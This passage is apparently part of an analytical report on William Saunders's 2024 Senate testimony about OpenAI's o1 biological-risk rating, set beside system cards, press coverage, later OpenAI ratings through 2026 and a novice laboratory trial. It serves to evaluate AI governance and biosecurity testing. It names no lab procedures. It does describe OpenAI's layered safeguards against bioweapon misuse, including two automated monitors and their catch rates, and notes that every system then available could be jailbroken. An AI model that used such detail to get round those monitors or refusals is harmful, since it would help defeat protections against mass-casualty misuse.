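- legal protection for whistleblowers who report a suspected harm or risk to society, as well as those who report a suspected crime
- third-party testing both before and after deployment
- sharing of the test results
- an independent oversight organisation, along with mandatory transparency requirements, as in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

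He did not specify who should see the test results, or what should happen if they were alarming.

### Saunders's answers to Blumenthal

Blumenthal asked every question that Saunders answered. Saunders came closest to discussing o1's rating when Blumenthal asked about Jan Leike, Saunders's manager for much of his time at OpenAI. Blumenthal read out part of Leike's resignation message, in which Leike worried that the company was not on course to solve the safety problems of its next models, and asked whether the witnesses agreed.

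Saunders took Leike to mean that OpenAI was not ready for models with catastrophic risks, "such as high risk models under the preparedness framework". He explained that these were systems that could "start to assist novices in creating biological weapons" or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. He had now told the senators that o1 could help experts and that a High-risk model could help novices, which is the distinction between Medium and High on OpenAI's scale. But he did not tell them that OpenAI had placed o1 one level below High. A senator could have worked that out only by remembering the word "experts" from his opening statement and knowing how the scale worked.

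He then said that before a company could handle a High-risk model, it would need enough security to prevent anyone from stealing the model before the developers understood what it could do. It would also need a way to release a model that many people wanted for good purposes but that could, in some circumstances, help someone build a biological weapon. Refusals would not be enough, he said, because people could jailbreak every AI system then available despite the companies' efforts. He did not cite OpenAI's own system card, which showed that o1's resistance to jailbreaks was imperfect.

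When Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers, Saunders described the non-disparagement agreement he faced when he resigned and repeated the open letter's point that protecting only reports of illegal conduct would be too narrow. Toner agreed and said that an employee would have to guess whether an existing statute applied. Mitchell said she knew of no agency an employee could call for advice. Blumenthal noted that whistleblower law might not cover a company's failure to develop safety features. That summer, OpenAI had told the five senators that employees had ways to raise safety concerns, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

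Blumenthal also asked whether AI companies rewarded their staff for safety work. Saunders answered that OpenAI put a high value on "maintaining research velocity", and so resisted security measures that would slow its researchers. On testing, he said the company often chose a release date, began promising it to customers, and decided how much safety work to do only "after picking how quickly you want to ship". He said office politics also affected that decision.

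This explained what he had meant by putting speed before rigour, but he again named no model. Earlier in the hearing, Toner had said that OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that it knew might upstage it, and that people inside the company had since questioned whether it had fully carried out its safety commitments beforehand. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that the five senators gave a similar account in their July letter, citing a Washington Post report that OpenAI had sped through GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May deadline. The complaint therefore had some support for GPT-4o, but nobody at the hearing offered evidence that OpenAI had rushed its tests of o1.

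Saunders made his most specific suggestion for regulation when Blumenthal asked whether it would hold back innovation. He thought a disaster would do more harm to innovation, as Chernobyl had harmed nuclear power, and that if a foreign government stole a dangerous system, the two countries could end up afraid of each other. He favoured testing systems for dangerous capabilities and "adding requirements only when that point is reached". Companies had begun to adopt voluntary frameworks of this kind, but no law enforced them. He wanted the rules settled in advance, because a company that had spent billions on a system would find it hard to hold it back over an unresolved safety concern.

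This amounts to giving something like the Preparedness Framework the force of law. It would have addressed one weakness of the framework, that OpenAI could change its own rules or fail to follow them. But Saunders did not say who should set the thresholds, and the case of o1 suggests that this matters a great deal. If a law had let companies decide how much help was "meaningful", OpenAI would still have made the judgment about o1.

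At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he had thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" appearing within about three years. He added that it would probably take longer, but that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. He was estimating the chance that such a system would exist, not the chance of a catastrophe, and the figure was not specifically about biology.

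Harris told Blumenthal that the date might not matter much. At conferences, he had found that researchers who feared human extinction wanted almost the same policies he wanted for dealing with deepfakes and biased systems. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and would rather see models built for particular tasks. In *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) was encouraged by how well the witnesses got on. He placed Saunders and Toner in AI safety and the other two in AI ethics, two groups that had often accused each other of working on the wrong problems. At the hearing, they agreed on the need for regulation and whistleblower protection.

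### Toner on OpenAI's safety promises

Toner knew OpenAI's safety procedures from serving on its board. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) does not mention o1. It names the Preparedness Framework only in a footnote, alongside similar policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as a voluntary example of "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of capability. Toner called the approach helpful and urged Congress to develop stronger oversight that it could introduce as AI advanced.

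Her main text gives reasons to be wary of any company's risk rating. She wrote that the science of measuring AI risks was "extremely immature", with no agreed way to assess a model's dangers. Even companies that tried hard to act responsibly had no clear standard for how much testing was enough, and at some, the launch date determined how much safety work staff could do. Without independent audits, lawmakers had to rely on what companies told them about their own safety. She proposed a federal authority to license auditors, and rules requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their capability tests, safety tests and real-world incidents.

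Toner said more about the Preparedness Framework when Hawley asked about her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information on OpenAI's formal safety processes. One of those processes was a deployment safety board, set up to coordinate safety between OpenAI and Microsoft. Toner had just told Blumenthal that, according to public reports, Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without that board's approval. She described the framework to Hawley as a later and welcome step, saying "to the extent they execute on it, that's great". Besides compliance, she worried about how much influence the preparedness team would have after its leader's reported reassignment.

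Hawley then read out Altman's assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release and brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits. Hawley asked whether that was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could be described that way, but "the question is how much is enough", who decided, and under what incentives. She said a safety team might help shape a product from the beginning, or might receive it a couple of weeks before the launch deadline. She stressed that she was not describing a particular incident at OpenAI.

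When Hawley pressed Toner on whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended entirely on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right. This was the closest the senators came to examining the process behind o1's rating. Hawley could have tested Altman's assurance against o1, which OpenAI had released the previous week, but neither he nor Toner mentioned the model.

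### What the senators took up

Seven senators asked questions, and Hendrix's transcript shows how widely they ranged.

| Senator | Main subjects of questions |
|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | Shrinking safety teams, OpenAI's internal safeguards, whistleblowers, staff incentives, elections, child abuse images, open models, innovation |
| Josh Hawley | Altman's assurances about safety, competition with China |
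| Dick Durbin | Whether the government has the expertise to regulate AI |
| John Kennedy | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, licensing, liability |
| Amy Klobuchar | Payment for journalism, election deepfakes |
| Alex Padilla | The US AI Safety Institute's access to new models, how training data affects results |
| Marsha Blackburn | Privacy, Meta's use of people's posts for training, AI agents |

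During the hearing, no senator asked about o1, its biological finding or its rating, and the other witnesses did not mention the model aloud. Princeton CITP lists bioweapons among the lawmakers' concerns, but in the transcript only Saunders talks about AI helping to create them. Blumenthal came closest to the subject in his closing remarks, when he used research that makes viruses more dangerous so that scientists can learn to counter them as an analogy for technologies with both benefits and dangers. He did not ask whether AI could help someone make such a virus.

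Padilla raised the AI Safety Institute's recent agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which the companies would share models with government researchers before and after release, and asked Toner and Mitchell what they thought. Both approved in principle, but neither knew the details, and Toner said success would depend on the timing and kind of access. Padilla had the best opportunity to ask about o1, but he did not ask whether the institute had tested the model before its release five days earlier, or whether it agreed with OpenAI's rating.

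The format may explain some of this. Senators had five minutes each, some came and went because of a vote and other hearings, and several used their time to discuss their own bills. Saunders had also given them little to follow up on. Someone who had not read the system card would not have learned from his statement that OpenAI had a rating for biological risk, that o1's rating had just gone up, or that a rating one level higher would have barred its release.

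Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, offers a broader explanation for what the subcommittee asked and did not ask. She analysed all six of its AI hearings and argued that senators had largely adopted the technology industry's view of AI as hugely beneficial, unstoppable and bound up with the national interest. The statements she quotes come from the earlier hearings, and the September hearing only partly fits her account. Hawley invited Toner to explain why competition with China was a poor excuse for inaction, and Blumenthal repeatedly said that companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. But Blumenthal also dismissed the idea of banning AI because of its "enormous potential for good", and Saunders assumed in his requests that companies would keep building more powerful systems.

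Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), the printed record of the subcommittee's hearing a year earlier, includes witnesses' replies to such questions. In August 2026, the committee's web page for the 17 September 2024 hearing had the four written testimonies but no written replies from Saunders or any other witness.

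## How accurately the testimony and the press conveyed the rating

Saunders told the senators about o1's biological risk in one 30-word sentence. He accurately described what the model could do, in nearly the same words as OpenAI, but left out OpenAI's "Medium" rating of the risk. He also went beyond the evidence when he called o1 the first system to show such a risk. Journalists who wrote about the system card generally reported the rating, sometimes under alarming headlines. Three published accounts of the hearing did not mention the rating.

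### The sentence and the system card

The table compares OpenAI's summary of its biological tests with what Saunders told the subcommittee.

| OpenAI's summary | Saunders's sentence |
|---|---|
| The models can help experts | "capable of helping experts" |
| The help is with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat | "in planning to reproduce a known biological threat" |
| This meets the threshold for Medium | Missing |
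| The risk is limited, because such experts already know the field well | Missing |
| The capability may be an early sign of what is coming | "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk" |
| The models do not enable non-experts, who would still lack laboratory skills | Missing |

Saunders kept the two most important words, "experts" and "known". Without "experts", he would have been describing a model that could help anyone, and without "known", one that might help invent new weapons. OpenAI would have rated either model High. He dropped "operational", which was a small loss. The word hinted that the o1 models had done well on questions about the practical stages of making a biological weapon and poorly on questions about coming up with ideas.

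A listener could also have taken "capable of" to mean that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could get this help, although the released models refused many dangerous requests. In a separate exercise on planning biological and other real-world attacks, OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini either refused the most serious requests or answered them too poorly to help the attackers its testers had in mind. Still, OpenAI gave the models the same Medium rating with safeguards as without, so Saunders did not overstate the company's position.

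Omitting the Medium rating was more serious than omitting OpenAI's remark that the risk was limited. Without the rating, the senators heard that o1 could help experts but had no way to tell whether OpenAI regarded this as a minor concern or an emergency. The remark would have added less, because it came largely from OpenAI's definition of Medium and the senators could have guessed from the word "experts" that few people were in a position to benefit.

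The statement about non-experts was the most important omission, because it was OpenAI's reason for not rating the model High, which allowed the company to release it. It was also the claim with the weakest evidence, as Righetti later argued. Saunders may have had good reason not to repeat a reassurance he could not check, but he could have told the senators that OpenAI had made this claim without testing it on any novices. That current example would have illustrated the problem he was describing better than his general complaint about rushed testing did.

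### Was o1 the first?

Saunders called o1 "the first system" to show steps towards biological weapons risk. OpenAI's ratings fit the narrower claim that o1 was the company's first such system. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats in August 2024, and it rated o1 one level higher. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti also described o1-preview as a change from "GPT-4o and older models" in how much it helped trained experts. Outside scientists who tried o1-preview found a couple of requests with both legitimate and harmful uses that it answered correctly but GPT-4o had not.

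Whether o1 was "first" depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for Medium. The Preparedness Framework was only nine months old, so there were few earlier ratings to compare. GPT-4o had also substantially raised novices' scores on written biological questions, which could reasonably be called a step towards biological weapons risk, but OpenAI still rated it Low. o1 was the first model whose help to experts OpenAI judged large enough for Medium.

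The claim is doubtful if applied to the whole industry, and the subcommittee had already heard evidence against it. On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that the company had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts how AI might contribute to the misuse of biology, according to the record published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which helps prevent attacks. Amodei said Anthropic had found that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably", and he called this "the first nascent signs of danger".

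Amodei's warning to senators was very close to what Saunders said about o1 nearly fourteen months later. It was broader in one respect, because Amodei worried that AI would let many more people misuse biology, while Saunders spoke only of experts. Amodei expected that AI systems might be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years, and he called this a grave threat to national security. Anthropic had briefed government officials on the results, which they found "disquieting".

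Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, four of the seven senators who questioned Saunders and the other witnesses, had attended the 2023 hearing. Blumenthal had opened it by talking about AI and "pandemic-grade viruses", and noted that some witnesses expected severe biological dangers within two years. None of the four mentioned in September 2024 that they had heard of an earlier sign of this risk.

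Amodei's testimony does not completely refute Saunders's, for two reasons. Amodei did not name the tools or describe the tests in his opening statement, so an outsider could not compare those tools with o1. OpenAI, by contrast, published its methods and many of its scores. Anthropic's later tests also give Saunders some support, because Claude 3 did not trigger the company's hard CBRN tests even though Anthropic had seen warning signs in 2023.

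Saunders could have avoided the problem by calling o1 the first system that OpenAI had rated above Low for biology. A more precise description would also have helped the senators ask whether the danger was arriving as soon as Amodei had forecast. By September 2024, more than a year of his two-to-three-year forecast had passed, and OpenAI was saying that its best model helped experts but did not enable novices.

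### Known threats and novel weapons

Just before the sentence about o1, Saunders warned that AGI could help create novel biological weapons. Only the word "known" separated that future danger from the present one, so a senator listening could easily have understood that o1 was already partway to helping people invent new weapons.

OpenAI had not reported any such ability. On its scale, a model that could help an expert develop a novel threat would have been rated High. The two neighbouring sentences therefore described capabilities on opposite sides of OpenAI's limit for releasing a model.

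A senator who missed the distinction between new and known biological threats would mainly have misjudged what o1 contributed. That senator would not necessarily have overestimated how many people an attack could kill, because a known disease can be as deadly as a new one. Saunders also used different verbs, saying that AGI "could" assist with novel weapons and that o1 "is" capable of helping with known ones. He had a legitimate reason to discuss the two together, because OpenAI itself thought o1's ability might be an early sign of later developments.

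Saunders had little time. His statement was about 700 words, or roughly five minutes read aloud, and it covered several other subjects. He probably did not misunderstand the scale or want to hide the distinction between experts and novices, because he later correctly linked High-risk models to novices when answering Blumenthal.

Saunders could still have added a paragraph on o1's rating, or a footnote citing the system card, to his written testimony without using any speaking time. Toner's written testimony included explanations and footnotes that she did not read out. When Saunders finished speaking, Blumenthal assumed that he had shortened his remarks and promised to put the full text in the record, as Hendrix's transcript shows. But the text Saunders had submitted was almost exactly the speech he gave.

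Even in the speech, the missing information would have needed very little room. He could have said:

OpenAI has raised its biological risk rating from Low to Medium, the second of four levels, because its new AI system can help experts plan to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI considers this risk limited and says the system does not enable non-experts to create such a threat.

This version has 48 words, 18 more than the original, and would have taken about seven seconds longer to say. It includes the level, both limits and the change from GPT-4o, and it replaces the doubtful claim that o1 was the first system of its kind. It also makes clear that the assessment was OpenAI's rather than a discovery by Saunders, who had already left the company.

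The longer version would probably have sounded less alarming, and Saunders might have worried that "Medium" and "limited" would make the senators lose interest. But it would have given them an obvious reason to ask what OpenAI would have to do if the next model scored one level higher.

### The gold medal

Saunders could have made room for the extra seven seconds by shortening his 67-word story about a computing contest. That story was also less accurate than what he said about biology.

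Saunders did not name the competition in which OpenAI's system had supposedly gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal, but it was evidently the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on the same day as the system card, describes two results on the 2024 problems from a version of o1 trained further to improve its programming. In one, the model worked under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. It narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's article on the following year's contest, *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*.

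The model scored 362.14 points, above the gold medal threshold, when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the contest limit.

The limit on submissions matters because a contestant normally has to judge which answers are worth submitting. The specialised model produced many candidate programs for each problem, and under contest rules OpenAI's system had to choose 50 of them, partly by running them on test cases. Choosing at random would have scored only 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions, the system hardly needed to choose, since it could submit thousands of bad programs along with a good one. A member of OpenAI's reasoning team, posting as yummy on the programming site Codeforces, acknowledged that the programs behind the gold-level score were the best among 10,000 submissions, "so still a ways to go until top human performance".

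The first half of Saunders's comparison is also hard to support. OpenAI's announcement did not report how any earlier model had done at the olympiad, so it is unclear which system had failed to qualify. He may have been thinking of GPT-4o's weak results in simulated Codeforces contests, where it did better than only 11 per cent of human competitors. Or he may have mixed in a result from mathematics. GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 out of 15 problems on an exam used to select students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, while o1 solved 13.9 when OpenAI picked the best answers from 1,000 attempts. That score was high enough to qualify, but it was in a different subject and did not earn a medal.

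The olympiad model was also unavailable to the public. In simulated Codeforces contests, the released o1-preview did better than 62 per cent of competitors, the unreleased full o1 better than 89 per cent, and the olympiad model better than 93 per cent. Saunders treated these three models as one, "OpenAI's new system", and gave it the best score any of them had achieved, under the easiest conditions.

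Saunders could have said that a version of o1 trained for programming placed near the middle of the contest, and reached a gold-level score when OpenAI let it make far more attempts. That would still have been impressive, but it would have been weaker support for his next point, that someone might build AGI in as little as three years.

Saunders was right about where the technology was heading, but early. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI achieved a gold-level score at the olympiad under the normal limit of 50 submissions, using general-purpose models that it had not trained specially for the contest. But his testimony was about 2024, and a staff member who checked the gold medal claim against OpenAI's announcement might have started to doubt the biological finding too, although it was much better supported.

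### Press coverage of the system card

The "Medium" rating was public well before the hearing. One widely copied version of the news, which the blog post *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024) reproduces, appeared on the technology site Slashdot on 13 September, the day after the release. It reported that the new models had "meaningfully" increased the risk of misuse to create biological weapons, and that OpenAI had rated them "medium risk" for CBRN weapons.

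The word "meaningfully" comes from the Preparedness Framework's definition of Medium, which covers help in creating a known threat. It does not appear in OpenAI's summary of its biological tests. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk* also followed the definition closely when it reported, citing the Financial Times, that o1 had "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons. That claim is broader than OpenAI's finding, which was about planning how to reproduce a known threat.

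The headline of Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024), published the day before the hearing, overstated the rating most. It is false, because OpenAI had found that o1 could help experts with planning, not that it could create bioweapons. The article itself is more careful. It gives the Medium rating and mentions experts, but omits that the threats were known ones and that OpenAI did not think the models enabled non-experts. It also reports, as Saunders did not, that OpenAI considered the model safe to release under its own policies.

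All three accounts stressed that Medium was the highest risk level OpenAI had ever given a model. That was correct but easy to misread, because GPT-4o had already received a Medium rating overall in August for persuasion, and o1 set a new high only for CBRN. Readers who weren't also told that OpenAI's rules barred the release of any model rated above Medium would have missed why the next level mattered.

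The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* was the most accurate of these reports and, though short, conveyed more about o1's rating than the whole hearing did. It explained that the models could help experts plan to replicate known threats, that OpenAI considered this only a medium risk because such experts already knew a great deal, and that, according to OpenAI, non-experts could not use the models to create biological threats. It also reported the Medium rating for persuasion and noted that earlier models were similarly persuasive. It left out OpenAI's explanation that non-experts lack the laboratory skills needed, and its remark that the models' ability to help experts might be an early sign of later developments.

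None of these reports claimed that o1 could help create new kinds of biological weapon. The more common error was to leave out the word "known", so readers could not tell whether the experts might be making a known kind of weapon or a new one.

### Press coverage of the hearing

The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* reported Saunders's sentence about o1 accurately, including the experts and the known threat, but did not mention the Medium rating. The outlet had explained the rating properly in its article on the system card, but did not connect it to his testimony. It also repeated his gold medal claim without checking it, and described it as a result in "math and coding competitions", although Saunders had spoken only about computer science.

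The Decoder gave readers some context for Saunders's complaint about rushed testing. It mentioned the Washington Post's report that OpenAI had completed safety tests of GPT-4o in one week, and included OpenAI's reply that it had taken "no shortcuts in our safety process".

TechTarget left out the biological finding that OpenAI had just published. It quoted Saunders describing o1 as a sign of rapid progress towards AGI, and reported his warning that AGI could assist in creating novel biological weapons. Princeton CITP's account likewise mentions bioweapons only as a possible harm of AGI.

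| Account | Medium rating | Experts | Known threat | Limit on non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder on the system card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firstpost on the system card | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Decoder on the hearing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| TechTarget on the hearing | No | No | No | No |
| Princeton CITP on the hearing | No | No | No | No |

This pattern suggests that the structure of Saunders's statement affected how it was reported. He presented o1's biological finding as an illustration in a speech about AGI, and two of the three accounts covered AGI but left out the finding. None of the three confused known threats with novel ones, which was the other risk of putting the two sentences together.

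None of the three accounts shows Saunders citing the Medium rating by name. People who remember him doing so have probably combined his testimony with news reports from the previous few days, which often paired "medium risk" with "bioweapons". His answer to Blumenthal about High-risk models may have added to the confusion, because he mentioned the Preparedness Framework there, though not in connection with o1's rating.

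## OpenAI's biological risk ratings after the hearing, December 2024 to December 2026

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, eleven weeks after the hearing, and again rated it Medium for biological risk. Less than eight months later, after rewriting its scale, OpenAI was treating a new product as High, the level Saunders had said the company was not ready for. The table lists its main biological ratings.

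| Date | Model | Biological rating | Version of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Medium | 2023 |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Medium | 2023 |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | 2023 |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research | Medium | 2023 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Below High | 2025 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | 2025 |
| 7 August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | High | 2025 |
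| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | 2025 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | 2025 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | 2025 |

### The last Medium ratings

OpenAI justified the December rating in almost the same words as the September one, but it had better evidence. In September, o1-preview had matched human experts on a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. OpenAI now removed the answer options, so that models had to work out how to fix a faulty protocol, and gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates. Every model scored below the scientists' median of 42 per cent. That supported OpenAI's view that the models could not replace an expert in the laboratory.

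The results of the private test of tacit knowledge suggested the opposite. OpenAI now published the experts' scores, which it had left out in September. The median expert scored 57 per cent, and all the models scored higher. Righetti had complained that nobody could interpret o1-preview's score of 69 per cent. That score was above the median expert's but below the 80 per cent the experts achieved when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.

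OpenAI also tested whether the model could help invent new weapons, which it had not reported doing in September. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tried 34 scenarios with the pre-mitigation o1 and rated 22 Medium and 12 Low. The model could summarise published research on novel threats, but they found it added little to existing resources for designing them.

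The December card therefore supported the Medium rating better than the September card had. It still contained no test of novices, so OpenAI again relied on indirect evidence for its statement that o1 did not enable them to create biological threats.

OpenAI gave the same rating to o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. In the deep research system card, it warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to gain that ability soon.

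### What the 2025 revision did to "Medium"

OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It removed the Low and Medium levels, keeping only High and Critical, and narrowed the category from CBRN to biological and chemical threats. The table compares the old levels with the current ones, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) restates.

| What the model can do | 2023 level | Level since April 2025 |
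|---|---|---|
| Help experts create a known threat | Medium | Below High |
| Help people with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
| Help an expert develop a novel threat that is not highly dangerous | High | Below Critical, and not enough for High by itself |
| Let anyone at all create a known threat | Critical | High |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
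| Carry out the whole process without people | Critical | Critical |

The ability that Saunders described to the senators no longer has its own level. A model that greatly helps experts with known threats and a model that helps nobody are both rated below High. OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini below High the day after the revision, but they could have been anywhere in the old Low and Medium range, so the rating did not mean that they were safer than o1. OpenAI later wrote that its models before ChatGPT agent had already been "on the cusp" of High.

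OpenAI also changed what a "High" rating means. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards. Since April 2025, the rating has described what a model can do, and OpenAI may release a High model if it decides that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The practical change was smaller than it sounds, because safeguards could already make such a model releasable by lowering its rating. But the public rating no longer shows how much risk OpenAI thinks remains after safeguards. Someone who knew only the 2023 rules would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had broken them by releasing ChatGPT agent.

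The revised definition of High also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Small improvements can therefore add up to a High rating, even if no model is much better than the one before it. OpenAI used similar reasoning three months later.

### The first High rating

In June 2025, OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected coming models to reach a High rating for biological risk soon, Fortune (2025) reported. No OpenAI model had reached that level yet. OpenAI then released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. It combined deep research with a tool that operates a web browser, and could also run code.

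OpenAI called the decision precautionary. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acted because the model was a little better than predecessors already close to the threshold, and because the company believed that such small improvements could add up until a model crossed it.

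The results were mixed, which could explain the hesitation. With web access, ChatGPT agent scored above 20 per cent on long-form questions about each stage of creating a threat, including the ideas stage, where the o1 models had done poorly. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored higher than any other model tested on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but below the median expert.

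The biosecurity group SecureBio found a clearer advance in tasks that require combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also judged ChatGPT agent more accurate than earlier models at identifying the easiest ways to cause the most harm.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model trained not to refuse. They thought it would most benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work. The experts were more worried about a persistent novice with resources.

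Treating the model as High obliged OpenAI to add protections:

- It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.
- It ran two automated monitors on all the product's traffic. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second judged whether an answer was too dangerous to show.
- It scanned conversations for misuse, banned offenders and reserved the option of telling the police.
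- It offered rewards to selected researchers who found a single method of defeating the safeguards repeatedly, and began building a programme to give vetted scientists fuller access.

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards because each one let some dangerous content through. Training alone produced a safe response to 88 per cent of the hardest prompts written by specialist testers, compared with 78 per cent for o4-mini. The second monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test.

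These measures partly address Saunders's point to Blumenthal that refusals would not be enough for a High-risk model because people could jailbreak it. OpenAI had evidently reached the same view by July 2025.

### The ratings of 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High for biological risk. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, from the flagship to the cheapest.

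OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, as a precaution, rated it High too. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and, unlike in 2024, published the score on each test that it took as a sign of High capability. Astra reached that score on three. The table shows Astra's results on the three tests that OpenAI had also used, in some form, for the full o1.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
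|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly, and OpenAI arrived at 90 per cent by also giving it credit for 16 that it had declined to answer fully. That is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it makes the 90 per cent an upper limit. OpenAI was also considering retiring two of the tests because models may have become too good for them to be informative.

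These scores also cannot be compared with those of 2024, because the test format changed. On virology troubleshooting, the full o1 scored 59 per cent when it had to choose one answer to each question. Astra scored 55.8 per cent when it had to identify every true statement and no false ones.

OpenAI wrote that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It found no sign in four tests related to biological design that Astra had reached Critical.

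OpenAI also rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biological risk, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio tested Astra, the more capable of the two, before its release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the model's score on difficult virology questions at about 61 per cent, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra's and far above the experts' 21.6 per cent. But the model did worse than earlier ones on some other tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

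OpenAI has also begun testing skills closer to research itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which models predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. These abilities matter more for the Critical rating than for the old boundary between experts and novices.

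### Novices in a real laboratory

The best controlled evidence on novices comes from a trial run by the research organisation Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Righetti, who had criticised the o1 rating, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

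The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without written protocols or training in technique. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models were the best at the time from OpenAI (including o3 and o4-mini), Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

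Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Those with models succeeded more often at growing cells, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, but that difference was also just short of statistical significance. They tended to get further through the tasks even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

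The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The data are compatible with moderate help or none, but a large effect is unlikely, at least for these models and these beginners.

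The trial is also weak evidence about the models that OpenAI treats as High. Participants could not use GPT-5 until 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. For most of the trial, the main OpenAI models available were ones the company had rated below High, so a small effect is roughly what one would expect from those ratings.

A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, changed the explanation for the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose suitable fragments and a method of joining them, a step that can be done entirely at a computer.

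The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the failure to bad advice from the models. They found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes and handled poorly written questions better.

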